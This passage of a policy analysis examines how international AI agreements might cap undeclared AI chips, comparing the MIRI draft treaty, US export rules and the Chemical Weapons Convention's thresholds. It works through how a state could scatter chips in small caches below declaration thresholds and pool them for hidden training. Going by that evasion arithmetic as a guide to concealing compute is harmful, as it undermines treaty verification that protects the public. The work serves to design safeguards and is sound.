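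This seems inconsistent with Scher and colleagues' own reasoning. Some other plans would monitor only newly made chips, on the argument that these will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on "the absolute number of unmonitored chips" and not just on their share of the total, which is an argument for a national or worldwide limit. They seem to have left out such a limit because they expect few unmonitored chips to remain once governments have catalogued all the larger groups. They may be right, but the draft provides no way to find out.

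Other parts of the draft would limit the number indirectly, by having officials track new chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared facility. If this worked perfectly, the unmonitored stock could only shrink as old chips wore out. But the commentary on Article V assumes that trade in chips outside declared facilities will continue. It calls for governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, and it rejects compulsory registration of every sale.

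The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country could leave the agreement with a large stock. This would be a ceiling on a flow, like the Convention's limit of one tonne a year, but the draft gives no figure. Chip sales to countries that refuse to join would normally be denied.

The draft requires each government to find every group of more than 16 chips within 120 days, with no margin of error. An honest government that overlooked one university cluster of 20 chips would be out of compliance on day 121, in the same legal position as one that had hidden 20,000. In practice, the draft's process for settling disputes before anyone resorts to sanctions or force would have to distinguish between the two cases.

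### Country caps and small orders in the Diffusion Rule

The United States has come closer than anyone to combining a national ceiling with a threshold for small holdings. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the Department of Commerce that licenses sensitive exports, issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule divided countries into three tiers, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) describes. A group of close allies could buy with few restrictions, and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could buy almost nothing. Most other countries were in the middle tier, each with a cap.

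BIS measures chips by total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value it handles. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

The cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP in total from 2025 through 2027, or just under 50,000 H100s. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. Data centre companies that passed a security review received separate, larger allowances.

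The rule also exempted small orders. Each buyer in a middle-tier country could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these orders did not count toward the country's cap. The Biden administration presented the exemption as a convenience for universities, hospitals and research institutes, whose orders it considered clearly harmless.

The two numbers therefore did not add up to a limit on the whole country. Ten buyers that each took the full exempt amount in each of the three years would have received 51,000 H100s between them, slightly more than the national cap, and the cap would still have been untouched:

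10 buyers × 1,700 chips × 3 years = 51,000 chips

The American approach counted only licensed orders toward a country's ceiling, whereas Schedule 1 of the Convention counts even the undeclared output of small laboratories toward the one-tonne national limit. Counting only licensed orders was easier to administer, because officials can add up the licences they have granted more easily than orders that never needed one. It also suited the purpose of keeping very large data centres out of countries that the US government did not fully trust. As a limit on a country's total computing power, it would have missed chips bought through licence-exempt orders, especially where a government could set up ten companies to place them.

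None of this ever applied. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2025), and days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The rule stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, with its legal status unclear, until BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS also removed the small-order exemption, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). So there is no evidence of how the caps would have worked or how many buyers would have split their orders.

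### Half of American sales

The January 2026 rule applies only to China and Macau. BIS previously presumed it would refuse any licence to sell them advanced AI chips. It now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, such as NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X (Federal Register, 2026).

One of several conditions the seller must meet is a ceiling on exports. For each chip model, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of the total TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there. Both totals run from the model's first American sale to the date of the application. Because the chips compared are the same model, counting chips gives the same result as counting TPP. If American customers have bought 800,000 of a model, up to 400,000 may go to China and Macau.

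The ceiling rises as long as American customers keep buying the model and stops rising when they switch to a newer one. Each additional model that BIS allows adds its own allowance. The rule covers only exports from the United States, so it does not count chips that Chinese companies design themselves, chips smuggled into China or chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. The ceiling gives American buyers priority and keeps China's supply through this one channel below theirs, but it was not designed to cap China's total computing power.

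The rule would be hard to enforce. The seller supplies the figures, including the number of chips in use in the United States, but a chipmaker knows more about who bought its chips than about where the servers ended up. A distributor could buy chips in California and secretly send them to another country, and they would still increase the amount that may lawfully go to China. BIS has said it will routinely confirm the figures by "any methods it deems appropriate", without specifying any. The rule also doesn't explain how to combine the figures if several companies apply to export the same model.

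BIS received applications covering more than 3.4 million chips and had approved 879,868 of them, across 21 applications, by 11 May 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The buyers were companies with Chinese ties. If all the approved chips went to China itself, American customers would need to have bought at least 1.76 million of the same models to meet the 50 per cent condition. For all 3.4 million, they would need to have bought 6.8 million.

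In November 2026 a BIS spokesperson said that H200 licensing still rested on the January rule. By then, commercial and political decisions were limiting sales more than the ceiling was. NVIDIA had stopped shipping the licensed chips, although it had sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of them and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, where the government was steering companies toward domestic chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

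### The threshold for remote access

Chinese firms had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which did not breach any limit on shipments to China. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is aimed at that practice. Anyone who supplies covered chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

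The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats an estimate that this threshold equals about 750 H100s. At 15,824 TPP each, the figure is 758. A data centre could hold 100,000 H100s without reaching the threshold, as long as its Chinese customers use no more than 758 of them.

BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and balance work as one. MIRI's draft addresses the same problem partly with a threshold of 25 gigabits per second. That threshold is easy to check, but an operator can install a link that runs just below it. BIS's description is harder to evade in that way but leaves more room for dispute in each case. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster names BIS's threshold and its method of adding up sites as key issues that companies should consider commenting on.

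The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a foreign data centre begins to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, its owner or operator must obtain permission. Data centres that already provided this much computing power had 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media are exempt.

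The remote-access threshold has no national ceiling above it. Twenty unconnected data centres in different countries could each provide 700 H100s to Chinese customers, 14,000 in all, and none would cross the threshold. The rule relies on the difficulty of training one large model on chips that are not linked. It also relies on chip sellers, whom BIS expects to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers, and to treat missing answers as a warning sign that they must resolve before shipping.

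Importing countries have begun to collect figures too. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Such figures could serve the same purpose as the import totals that governments send to the OPCW, if the exporting country published comparable ones.

### What the drafters took from the Convention

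Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention several times, mostly for its rules on weapons and seldom for those on industry. They model their challenge inspections on the Convention's. To support requiring that all larger groups of chips sit in declared facilities, they point to the 97 chemical weapons production facilities that States Parties declared, most of which inspectors have seen destroyed. Their ban on selling chips to outsiders has a precedent in the Convention's ban on transferring chemical weapons, and the American law that implemented the Convention shows that a government can bind private companies to a treaty. For numerical caps on training, they cite other agreements, such as the 1974 treaty that limited Soviet and American underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

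The MIRI draft borrows the challenge inspection but requires its Executive Council to approve each one, whereas the OPCW's council can only vote to stop an inspection. The Executive Council's decisions to act require consensus. Read on its own, that article would let either the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. Both would still have their intelligence agencies, and the draft forbids interference with them.

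### The number that nobody has set

The studies that focus on verification don't set a tolerance either. Baker's 2023 paper discussed the risk of many undeclared chips but didn't settle how many would be too many. In 2025, Baker and co-authors described six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers. They limited the study to AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. That scope indicates the scale they were worried about, but it doesn't imply that a thousand missing chips would be acceptable.

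A tolerance would have to apply to a specific calculation. The natural one compares what a country has bought with what it can show:

unexplained chips = chips made or imported − chips exported − chips certified as destroyed − chips in the register

Under the MIRI draft, this figure would be above zero even if every government complied, because the register leaves out groups below the threshold. Suppose a country has imported 1,000,000 H100s, exported none, destroyed 20,000 under supervision and registered 950,000. The remaining 30,000 could be 2,000 lawful groups of 15 in laboratories and small companies. They could also be chips that owners lost or scrapped before the agreement began, or one secret data centre. Scher and colleagues would give international inspectors samples of the sales records to help them trace some of the 30,000. The draft sets no limit on untraced chips above which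 other governments may treat the gap as a violation.

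## How much computing power could small undeclared caches add up to?

The 30,000 unexplained chips in that example are hypothetical, but smuggling gives some idea of how many AI chips really go missing. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had still supplied Chinese buyers with about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the time and roughly a third of China's.

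### Two ways to count smuggled chips

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI estimated the total separately at each of these two points.

One list of diverted or missing chips, compiled from indictments and press investigations, totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, but NVIDIA could find the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations on the list have not been proven in court.

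The report then lowers the estimate to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and raises it to allow for unnoticed smuggling. The second adjustment is much larger. It assumes a detection rate with a median of about 25 per cent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The report's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent for this rate, while a footnote gives 10 to 60. For the same number of detected chips, a rate of 10 per cent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 per cent. This method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

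The other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, the model assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for much bigger sellers from April to July 2025, when the US had also blocked the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. It then scales up the result, assuming that about 18 per cent of smuggled chips bypass dealers. The median estimate is about 700,000 chips, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

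The final figure of 660,000 is a weighted average that gives more weight to the first route, because indictments list specific quantities. Averaging also makes the interval narrower than either route's own, which is justified only if the routes are independent. Some of the same cases appear in the evidence for both, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

Earlier estimates were lower but overlapped with this one. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, put the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000. It also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The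 agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, since the ChinaTalk figure built on the CNAS model and Epoch AI borrowed part of it.

These figures all count chips that the United States did not mean China to have, not chips that would be undeclared under an agreement. If China joined an agreement and complied, it could register all of them, and their owners would have little reason to object, because reselling the chips is legal there. The estimates do show that several hundred thousand chips can get past US export controls in about two years.

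The only estimate of undeclared chips is a guess by a member of the MIRI team behind the draft agreement, who thinks that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring even if governments carried out the whole plan. No calculation supports the range, and the team member says that nobody knows the real number. The range depends on inspectors finding the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones. The team member also expects the hidden stock to shrink as old chips wear out, though there are no good estimates of how long that takes.

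If 660,000 H100-equivalents is 3 per cent of the world's stock, the whole stock was about 22 million at the end of 2025. On the MIRI guess, between 97.7 and 99.95 per cent of the world's AI computing power would therefore be registered.

### From caches to training runs

A government that wanted to hide its chips from satellites and inspectors could spread them over many small caches. At 16 H100-equivalents per cache, 10,000 chips would fill 625 caches and 500,000 would fill 31,250. If each cache held one standard server of eight H100s, those numbers would double to 1,250 and 62,500.

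Such caches would be easy to overlook. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 16 need about 11 kilowatts, which a small workshop might use. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images as somewhat useful for finding sites with 1,000 chips and useless for finding smaller ones. Under their timetable for the draft agreement, officials would not register the smallest covered groups of chips until the second year, although the draft itself sets a deadline of 120 days.

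Scher and colleagues calculated how long various numbers of H100s would take to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a hidden training run. They assume that each chip works in 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, which is about 10^15 FLOP per second. The table gives their results, rounded, for up to 10,000 chips. Everything else in it is scaled up from their figures.

| H100-equivalents | Caches of 16 | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
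|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 63 | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 625 | About a day | 1.6 years |
| 500,000 | 31,250 | Half an hour | 12 days |
| 660,000 | 41,250 | Under half an hour | 9 days |

The last column uses a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is close to the largest that anyone has publicly estimated. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass an estimated 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI has found economic reasons to expect that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. In nine months, 10,000 hidden chips could not finish the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run, but about 21,000 could.

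The table's speed assumption is optimistic. If the chips used 16-bit arithmetic and ran at 40 per cent of peak speed, every time in it would be two and a half times as long. The larger run would then take 10,000 chips four years and 500,000 chips a month.

More seriously, the table treats the scattered chips as one perfect computer. In a real data centre, the chips exchange results after every training step, over links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. Caches in different towns would have to do this over much slower connections.

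### Training across separate sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of training a model across several sites. Large technology companies can link a few of their own data centres, and volunteers or small firms can pool their computers over the internet.

The first approach needs sites and cables that nobody could hide. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* judged it technically feasible to spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites connected by a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. Each site would use hundreds of megawatts, so any agreement with a threshold would cover all of them.

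Small caches would depend on the second approach, for which ordinary methods are far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model with 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a single exchange of results would take about eight days and the full training run about 5,000 years.

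Researchers work around this by making sites communicate less often and send less data each time. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model alone for up to several hundred steps. The sites then share the total change to each copy, average these changes and resume training from the same updated model. They can also send only the largest changes, in a low-precision number format, and save the rest for later rounds.

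The biggest demonstration so far used a version of this method. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They call it the largest pre-training run that separate participants have carried out over the internet. A standard approximation gives its size:

6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

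Up to 20 participants trained the model at any one time, each with at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips. They alternated between 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, which were less than a hundredth of the normal size. The chips were computing about 94.5 per cent of the time, even though the upload speed was only 110 megabits per second. The model scored 67.1 per cent on a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 of similar size, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on some other tests than Llama 2, which dates from 2023.

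This run was about half the size that the MIRI draft would ban, so doubling the training by the same method would reach the limit. Each participant had eight B200s, or roughly 20 H100-equivalents, which would put each site just over the draft's threshold. The links between sites were more than 200 times slower than the 25 gigabits per second at which the draft treats chips as connected. The draft would still cover the group because it also counts chips networked to work on one task, but inspectors would first have to learn about the shared task.

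A second demonstration used much weaker machines. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split a model with 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages, so that no participant ever held all of it. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of computing power, the pooled chips processed 63 per cent as much text as H100s in a data centre would have, and the model learned almost as well. By the same approximation, the run used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or a fortieth of the draft's limit.

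Pooling also gets less efficient as sites multiply. Epoch AI cites tests in which going from one site to eight cost as much as losing a third of the computing power. If the same penalty applies at every further eightfold increase, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre. Applying that rule to the caches in the table gives these results:

| H100-equivalents | Caches | Extra computation needed | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
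|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 625 | 3.5 times | 5.6 years |
| 500,000 | 31,250 | 7.5 times | About 3 months |

These corrections extend a result for eight sites to tens of thousands, and nobody has tested whether it holds that far.

Memory is another obstacle to the larger run. Developers often train on about 20 tokens per parameter, and by that rule a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would suit a model with about two trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill 2,000 gigabytes, and training needs several times more. The draft's threshold allows each cache only 1,280 gigabytes, so the caches would have to split the model between them, as Avraham and colleagues did, but with a model more than 200 times larger.

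So the training times in the 10^24 FLOP column are more reliable than those in the 5 × 10^26 FLOP column. Experiments in training across separate sites over the internet have already come within a factor of about two of 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit, and a slowdown of three or four times would only stretch a day to several days. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is a thousand times larger than any of those experiments.

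Epoch AI expects decentralised training projects to stay behind the largest data centres for the rest of the decade, even though their scale has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. It considers decentralised training at the largest scale technically feasible, and its main reason for doubt is that volunteers and small firms will struggle to gather enough chips. A government with 500,000 hidden chips would not have that problem. It could also pay for much faster connections than a volunteer has at home, though the extra traffic might reveal the caches.

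### Work that needs no pooling

Running a trained model takes far less coordination than training one. A model with 671 billion parameters occupies about 670 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so a full copy fits easily in the memory of a cache of 16 H100s. Each of the 31,250 caches in the table could run its own copy, answering questions or writing code independently, with only an ordinary connection to receive tasks and return results. Total capacity would grow in proportion to the number of caches.

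The MIRI draft would mostly permit this work, since it is meant to stop the training of more capable models while allowing the use of existing ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this choice depends on timing. If somebody trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, an agreement would also have to control its use, which they expect would require more invasive measures. Hidden caches would matter much more then, because none of the losses from pooling would apply.

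Some training also divides easily among separate machines. Developers often improve an already trained model by having it attempt many problems, scoring the attempts and adjusting the model toward the better ones. Different machines can make the attempts, even with slightly outdated copies of the model. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, collecting attempts from more than 800 machines over the internet. Those machines used four times as much computing power as the ones adjusting the model.

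The draft limits this kind of further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new ones. By the arithmetic above, a single cache of 16 H100s would pass the lower limit in 73 days. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, many of which anyone can download. An offender could start from one of those without connecting two caches.

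A single cache could also be enough to find new training methods through small experiments. The MIRI researcher who made the guess about hidden chips cites early evidence that about two-thirds of recent advances in training methods needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Somebody would still have to show that a new method works at a larger scale.

### The total that a threshold leaves open

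A limit on each site caps the national total only if something also caps the number of sites. The Convention's exempt laboratories are so small that 10,000 of them together could make just under a tonne, but 10,000 caches of 16 H100s each would hold 160,000 chips. If pooled perfectly, those chips could finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 37 days. With the sixfold slowdown for 10,000 sites, the run would take about seven months, which is still within the nine months a company might consider worthwhile.

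Lowering the threshold from 16 to eight would halve what each cache could hold, but a government could double the number of caches. It would pay more for buildings and staff, and every extra site would add people who might reveal the secret. The expense and risk might deter a company or a criminal group, but a state that can already keep thousands of sites secret would probably accept them.

The alternative is to limit the total directly, which requires somebody to measure it. Suppose governments wanted to keep a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at least a year out of reach. With perfect pooling, they could tolerate about 16,000 undeclared H100-equivalents:

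5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ (10^15 FLOP per second × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 16,000 chips

If they trusted the penalty for scattered caches, they could tolerate about 85,000. Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips is 1.3 million wide, about 80 times the stricter figure and 15 times the looser one. Even the MIRI guess has a range nearly half a million wide.

An agreement would give inspectors much better evidence than press reports and indictments. They could compare manufacturers' production records and serial numbers with the register, and a few companies make nearly all the chips. But 16,000 chips is less than 0.1 per cent of a world stock of 22 million, so the count would have to be almost perfect. An error of 1 per cent would leave 220,000 chips in doubt. Megaspeed alone had a gap of 50,000 processors out of 136,000, even though its main supplier had sent people to count them.

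A lower training limit allows far fewer undeclared chips. Under the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same one-year margin would allow 32 undeclared H100s worldwide.

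## Does the Convention's two-level design carry over to undeclared chips?

The national ceiling on Schedule 1 chemicals also covers output from laboratories too small to require declaration. A chip agreement could likewise combine a ceiling with an exemption by registering larger sites and capping the total number of chips elsewhere.

### An illustrative scheme

Suppose an agreement has the four rules below. The 16-chip threshold and the idea of checking registers against sales records come from Scher and colleagues. The other numbers are invented for illustration, and no government has proposed this combination of rules.

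| Rule | Illustrative number | Convention rule that it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration threshold | Sites with more than 16 H100-equivalents | 30 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical at one plant |
| Inspection threshold | Sites with more than 100 H100-equivalents | 200 tonnes a year of Schedule 3 chemicals across a site |
| National ceiling on chips outside declared sites | 16,000 H100-equivalents | One tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, including the output of exempt laboratories |
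| National total, checked against sales records | Every AI chip in the country, once a year | Aggregate national data, which the OPCW compares between exporters and importers |

The ceiling of 16,000 is the number of hidden chips that, working together perfectly, would need a year to finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An agreement with the MIRI draft's much lower limit of 10^24 FLOP would need a ceiling close to zero. It would also need inspections at every declared site, because 100 H100s could finish such a run in about four months.

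Suppose a country's companies have made or imported 1,050,000 H100-equivalents, exported 30,000 and destroyed 20,000 under supervision. The register lists 985,000, with 950,000 at 60 sites open to inspection and 35,000 at 900 smaller declared sites.

1,050,000 − 30,000 − 20,000 − 985,000 = 15,000 chips outside declared sites

Of the country's 15,000 undeclared chips, universities and small firms own 11,000 in lawful groups of 16 or fewer, and nobody can trace the other 4,000. All 15,000 count toward the national ceiling, which leaves the country 1,000 chips below it.

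The scheme closes a gap in the MIRI draft, which would allow ten thousand groups of 15 chips in one country. Under this scheme, 1,066 such groups would use up nearly the whole national ceiling. It is also more lenient toward honest mistakes. A government that overlooked a university cluster of 20 chips would have to file a late declaration, but the cluster would add little to the national total. The OPCW already has a separate procedure for states that voluntarily report undeclared Schedule 1 facilities before inspectors find them.

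### Known stocks and unknown ones

The one-tonne ceiling limits material that a government knows about. The government approves the facilities and can order them to stop production if the total nears a tonne. No one controls the 4,000 untraced chips. A country could exceed its chip ceiling because bankrupt start-ups threw away servers without any paperwork, and no government order could make those chips traceable again.

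A ceiling also encourages states to use it in full. A government that treated the chip ceiling as an allowance could put 1,000 chips in a secret laboratory and, if asked, claim they had been lost.

The comparison with exempt laboratories is only a weak defence of the scheme. The laboratories' output is also unmeasured, but the 100-gram limit keeps it small. By contrast, 10,000 full caches of 16 chips would hold ten times the illustrative ceiling.

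A better defence is to treat the ceiling of 16,000 as a trigger for questions instead of an allowance. Falsifying the register or hiding a site that should be on it would be a breach however few chips were involved. The ceiling would only determine how large a gap must be before other governments could demand an explanation without evidence of bad intent.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses a number in much this way. It works with a "significant quantity" of each material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and designs its inspections to notice if that much goes missing. Baker's 2023 paper notes that Yugoslavia and South Korea reportedly diverted amounts of nuclear material far below these quantities. They had no right to do so, but the inspections were not designed to catch such small amounts. This kind of detection threshold is a closer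 model for a chip tolerance than anything in the Convention.

### A ceiling on something that industry needs

In their civilian uses, chips resemble phosgene much more than sarin, and the Convention sets no national ceiling on phosgene. The Convention's preamble, reproduced in the University of Oslo's *Chemical Weapons*, also lists free trade in chemicals among the members' aims. Following the phosgene precedent would mean no national ceiling on chips.

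But the illustrative ceiling applies only to chips outside declared sites. A company could buy another 500,000 chips as long as it registered them, and governments would not have to divide a quota among competitors. Trade could also continue. Scher and colleagues, for example, propose that officials track chip sales between members but normally approve them.

The ceiling would affect small owners more. Suppose 5,000 universities, clinics and firms each own one server with eight H100s. Each is below the declaration threshold, but together they hold 40,000 chips, two and a half times the ceiling. The government would have to bring at least 3,000 of the servers into the register. It could require a short annual return from every owner, as the United Kingdom does for companies that make or trade Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in any amount. It could also buy the chips outright, or offer cheap electricity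 to owners who move theirs into monitored facilities, as Scher and colleagues suggest. In a country with many small owners, the declaration threshold would in practice fall well below 16 chips.

An equal ceiling for every country would work badly. If all 193 States Parties to the Convention joined the chip agreement, they could together keep 3.1 million chips outside declared sites, or 14 per cent of the estimated world stock of 22 million. Ten allies could combine their shares, because a training run spread over the internet can cross borders. The Convention avoided arguments over who deserves more by giving every country the same one-tonne limit, but such arguments would be hard to avoid with chips. A ceiling in proportion to each country's stock would give the biggest allowances to the United States and China, whose hidden chips other governments have most reason to fear. A single world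 total, divided by negotiation, would be safer, but small countries would then ask why the two largest AI powers needed any undeclared chips.

### What covers the chips below the threshold?

The Convention's general purpose criterion applies even below the treaty's thresholds. A chip agreement would need a similar rule on use that covers every chip, including one in a student's computer.

The MIRI draft includes some of these elements. It forbids using small groups of chips for banned training and commits governments not to engage in or permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI", or artificial superintelligence. It also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent. That presumption doesn't apply to work below the limits.

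A chip version of the general purpose criterion might ban the use of AI chips, in any number, to carry out or contribute to a banned training run, and require the type, number and arrangement of a holder's chips to fit their claimed use. This wording is a sketch and does not come from any existing draft.

The test of quantity against purpose would catch a pattern that neither the site threshold nor the national ceiling would. A ministry with 15 chips in each of 600 warehouses would have 9,000 chips and still be below both limits, but if the warehouses were exchanging pieces of one model, the ministry would find the arrangement hard to explain. A hospital with eight chips for reading scans would easily pass the test.

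Proving a breach would be harder with chips than with chemicals. Inspectors in Syria could take samples and find traces of an agent made years earlier. An empty chemical bomb can itself be evidence. A chip that trained a banned model looks the same as one that answered customers' questions, and its owner can clear its memory in seconds.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest two methods that might work for verifying small-scale use of powerful models: security features built into the chips, and devices that record the data passing between them. Whistleblowing and interviews look unreliable because small-scale work needs so few people, and power sensors look unreliable because such work could fall within their margin of error. The two promising methods depend on hardware that inspectors have checked, which a secret cache of chips would not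 have. A rule on use could therefore make hidden training illegal without revealing any of it. The Convention's general purpose criterion has the same limit, since it outlawed the Assad government's chlorine attacks but did not uncover them.

### Numbers that go out of date

A tonne of sarin is as poisonous today as in 1993, so the Convention's ceiling is as strict now as it was then. AI chips, however, get faster, and developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Counting in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips but not for better training methods.

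Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and co-authors (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen threefold each year. To keep the same margin against the same capability, an agreement would have to cut its numbers at the same pace:

tolerance after *t* years = starting tolerance ÷ 3^*t*

| Years after the start | National ceiling | Site threshold |
|---|---|---|
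| 0 | 16,000 | 16 |
| 1 | 5,300 | 5 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 2 |
| 3 | 590 | Less than 1 |

By the third year a single H100 would exceed the site threshold. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind most of today's large language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery would reduce a safe ceiling of 16,000 chips to about 2,200 as soon as somebody published it.

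If the MIRI draft's research ban worked, the numbers could stay the same. If it only slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the ceiling would still have to fall to about 4,700 after three years.

Baker and colleagues' threshold moves in the opposite direction. They set it at thousands of whatever chips are high-end at the time, so that it follows the largest training runs as these grow. They chose this partly because one year's industrial computing power may be a later year's consumer hardware. They doubt that any agreement could keep a particular capability out of reach forever. In their view, verifiers would monitor the most advanced systems so that governments could prepare defences before the capabilities spread.

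The proposals disagree because their aims differ. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a capability from appearing anywhere, so their limits have to fall, while Baker and colleagues want to see new capabilities early, so their limits can rise. Unless a research ban proves very effective, the table supports the second aim, because a falling limit would drop below one chip, which no government could enforce. A tolerance for undeclared chips would then provide a few years of delay and would need an expiry date or a plan for what comes next.

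The Convention is a poor guide to changing numerical limits quickly. A full amendment under Article XV needs a majority of all States Parties in favor and none against, and it takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty Article 15*. Administrative or technical changes to the annexes follow a simpler route. If the Executive Council recommends such a change, one member's objection sends it to the annual conference for a decision instead of blocking it.

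Members first used the simpler route for changing the chemical lists to cover Novichok-type agents. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted one of the proposals on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*. The conference approved it on 27 November 2019, and it took effect on 7 June 2020, 600 days after the proposal. China Daily reported that the Director-General, Fernando Arias, called it the first update to the lists in the Convention's history. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would drop to about a sixth in 600 days.

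That change only added chemicals to a list. Lowering a chip ceiling would force governments to find and register chips they had been free to ignore, and a government that opposed the cut could argue that it was too important to count as technical. If it won that argument, the Convention's rules would send the proposal to the full amendment procedure, where one vote against can block it.

The MIRI draft's emergency power to lower the site threshold is faster, but the United States or China could block the change after 30 days. A schedule written into the agreement might be harder to block. The ceiling would fall by a fixed proportion every year unless the members voted to pause it, so a deadlock would let the reduction go ahead, just as a deadlocked OPCW Council lets a challenge inspection go ahead. But nobody knows the right rate of decline in advance, and a schedule that was too steep would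 put honest governments in breach.

Each reduction in the threshold would also require new owners to register. Lowering it from 16 to five would cover every standard server of eight H100s. The Convention had no rules for declarations after a change to Schedule 1, so in 2020 the OPCW's staff had to adapt the existing deadlines. An agreement whose threshold is expected to fall every year should set a registration period for new owners from the start.

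### Stocks, flows and running time

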